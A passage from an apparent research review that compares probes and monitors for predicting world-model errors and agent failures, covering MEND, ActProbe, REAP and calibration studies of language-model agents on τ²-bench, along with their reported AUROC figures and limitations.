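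Aadithiyan trained a separate world model and probe for each task, so the experiment didn't test transfer between tasks. Recent surprises accounted for 86% of the variation on a pendulum task but only 26% on a reaching task.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes that signals based on a world model's predictions can have the same weakness, staying overconfident when the model meets an unfamiliar combination of state and action. Its method tracks how much experience supports each prediction. In one navigation test, using this measure to choose actions reduced the steps needed to reach the goal from 362 to 190.

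Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, looked for false predictions in world models that work with images. They trained a separate network on real transitions, without examples of errors, to learn which states can follow a given state. The network scored each prediction by its estimated distance from a possible next state. The AUROC was 0.801 in a simple environment with a wall and 0.691 in a maze.

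Unlike a hidden-state probe, the detector reads the predicted state instead of the internal activations that produced it. The researchers also trained it on data from the same environment they tested it in, so the 0.801 is weak evidence of how it would perform in a new environment with other rules.

MEND's results also show a problem that would affect an agent's predictions of consequences. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that can't occur at all, such as an agent standing inside a wall, from states that can occur but not as a result of the chosen action. The main detector ignores the action, so it is suited to impossible states. To detect the other kind of error, the researchers trained a network to infer the action from the predicted change, then compared the inferred action with the real one. This check had an AUROC of 0.490, which is about chance level.

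Their explanation is that the world model has already taken the action into account, so even its false predictions look consistent with the action. In the online shop, an order for a medium blue shirt is a possible state, and the one you would expect after choosing "medium" and then "blue". The prediction is false only because this shop resets the size.

### Robots on tasks they have not practised

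Robot studies measure most clearly how hidden-state probes perform on new tasks, although these probes predict failed episodes rather than false predictions about the next state. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on robot-control models in two simulators, LIBERO and RoboCasa. The paper's own detector, also called ActProbe, uses the size of the robot's planned movements, how much each plan differs from the previous one, the time elapsed and a description of the task, but not hidden states.

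One of the alternatives was SAFE-MLP, a small neural network that takes the control model's hidden states as input. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failure from the first quarter of an episode.

| Control model and simulator | Hidden-state probe, familiar tasks | Hidden-state probe, new tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
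| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.738 |

The two methods performed equally well on familiar tasks, but on new ones the hidden-state probe's score fell by 0.117 and ActProbe's by only 0.022. Huang and colleagues suggest that hidden states mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour, so a probe learns to recognise the training tasks. Such overfitting is plausible with only 50 training episodes per task. Similarly, a probe with only three inputs handled a change of answer format better than probes on raw hidden states did.

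The figures pool episodes from different tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty. ActProbe could learn about difficulty from the task description, which it depends on heavily. For tasks like opening doors and drawers, its AUROC was 0.830 with the correct description and 0.491 with one from an unrelated category.

The new tasks used the same simulators, so the physical rules didn't change. Huang and colleagues also tested a much larger shift, from simulation to a real humanoid robot. ActProbe gave the correct verdict in 11 of 24 trials, compared with five for the hidden-state probe. Every trial was either a success or a failure, so one of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been correct in at least 12. Huang and colleagues still present the result as successful transfer because ActProbe beat the alternatives they tested.

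Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a monitor that comes closer to consequence prediction. One part judges from camera images whether an episode is going wrong. The other takes the robot's proposed movements, predicts a compressed description of what the cameras will show afterwards, and estimates the risk of failure from that description before the robot moves. When the researchers substituted movements from another episode of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, so it does make use of the proposed action. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, and 0.5 is chance.)

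The full monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.770 on the ten LIBERO tasks when its training included all of them. When trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three, it reached 0.677. A hidden-state probe scored 0.653 on the same three tasks. The difference of 0.024 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.07 across the monitor's training runs.

Even for this modest result, Liu and colleagues needed successful episodes of the three new tasks to set the alarm thresholds, and a robot would not have these on its first attempt. The monitor's risk estimates are also about how the whole episode turns out, not whether its prediction of the next image is correct.

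### Uncertainty in language-model agents

The main experiments in the two 2026 papers on uncertainty in language-model agents use signals from the agents' output and give no results for hidden-state probes, so the papers do not fill the gap.

Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and calling tools. They averaged token-probability measures and stated confidence over each episode and used the averages to predict whether the agent would succeed, with AUROCs from 0.468 to 0.685. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed episodes than of successful ones, so an agent's growing confidence did not indicate that it would succeed.

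They also examined 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four evaluate every turn. This is one reason researchers usually train probes on the outcomes of whole episodes.

Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all the steps in one calibration score hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

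Good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for a whole run. Suppose an agent makes ten predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the errors always occur together, it is 90%. In an unfamiliar environment, errors are likely to occur together, because one false belief about a rule affects every action that depends on it. An agent that doesn't know about the shop's size reset will be wrong about every shirt for which it chooses the size first.

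*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that hidden states give a more reliable confidence signal than an agent's text or attention statistics. But the signal is about whether the agent succeeds, not whether it has predicted the next state correctly.

Researchers could use the five environments in *From Word to World* to test whether a probe works in an unfamiliar environment. They could train the probe on a model's right and wrong predictions in four of them, test it on the fifth, and compare it with the model's token probabilities. They could then make two versions of the fifth environment that show the same text before an action but follow different rules. If a probe could tell the two versions apart before the agent had seen any results, that would suggest information had leaked into the test.
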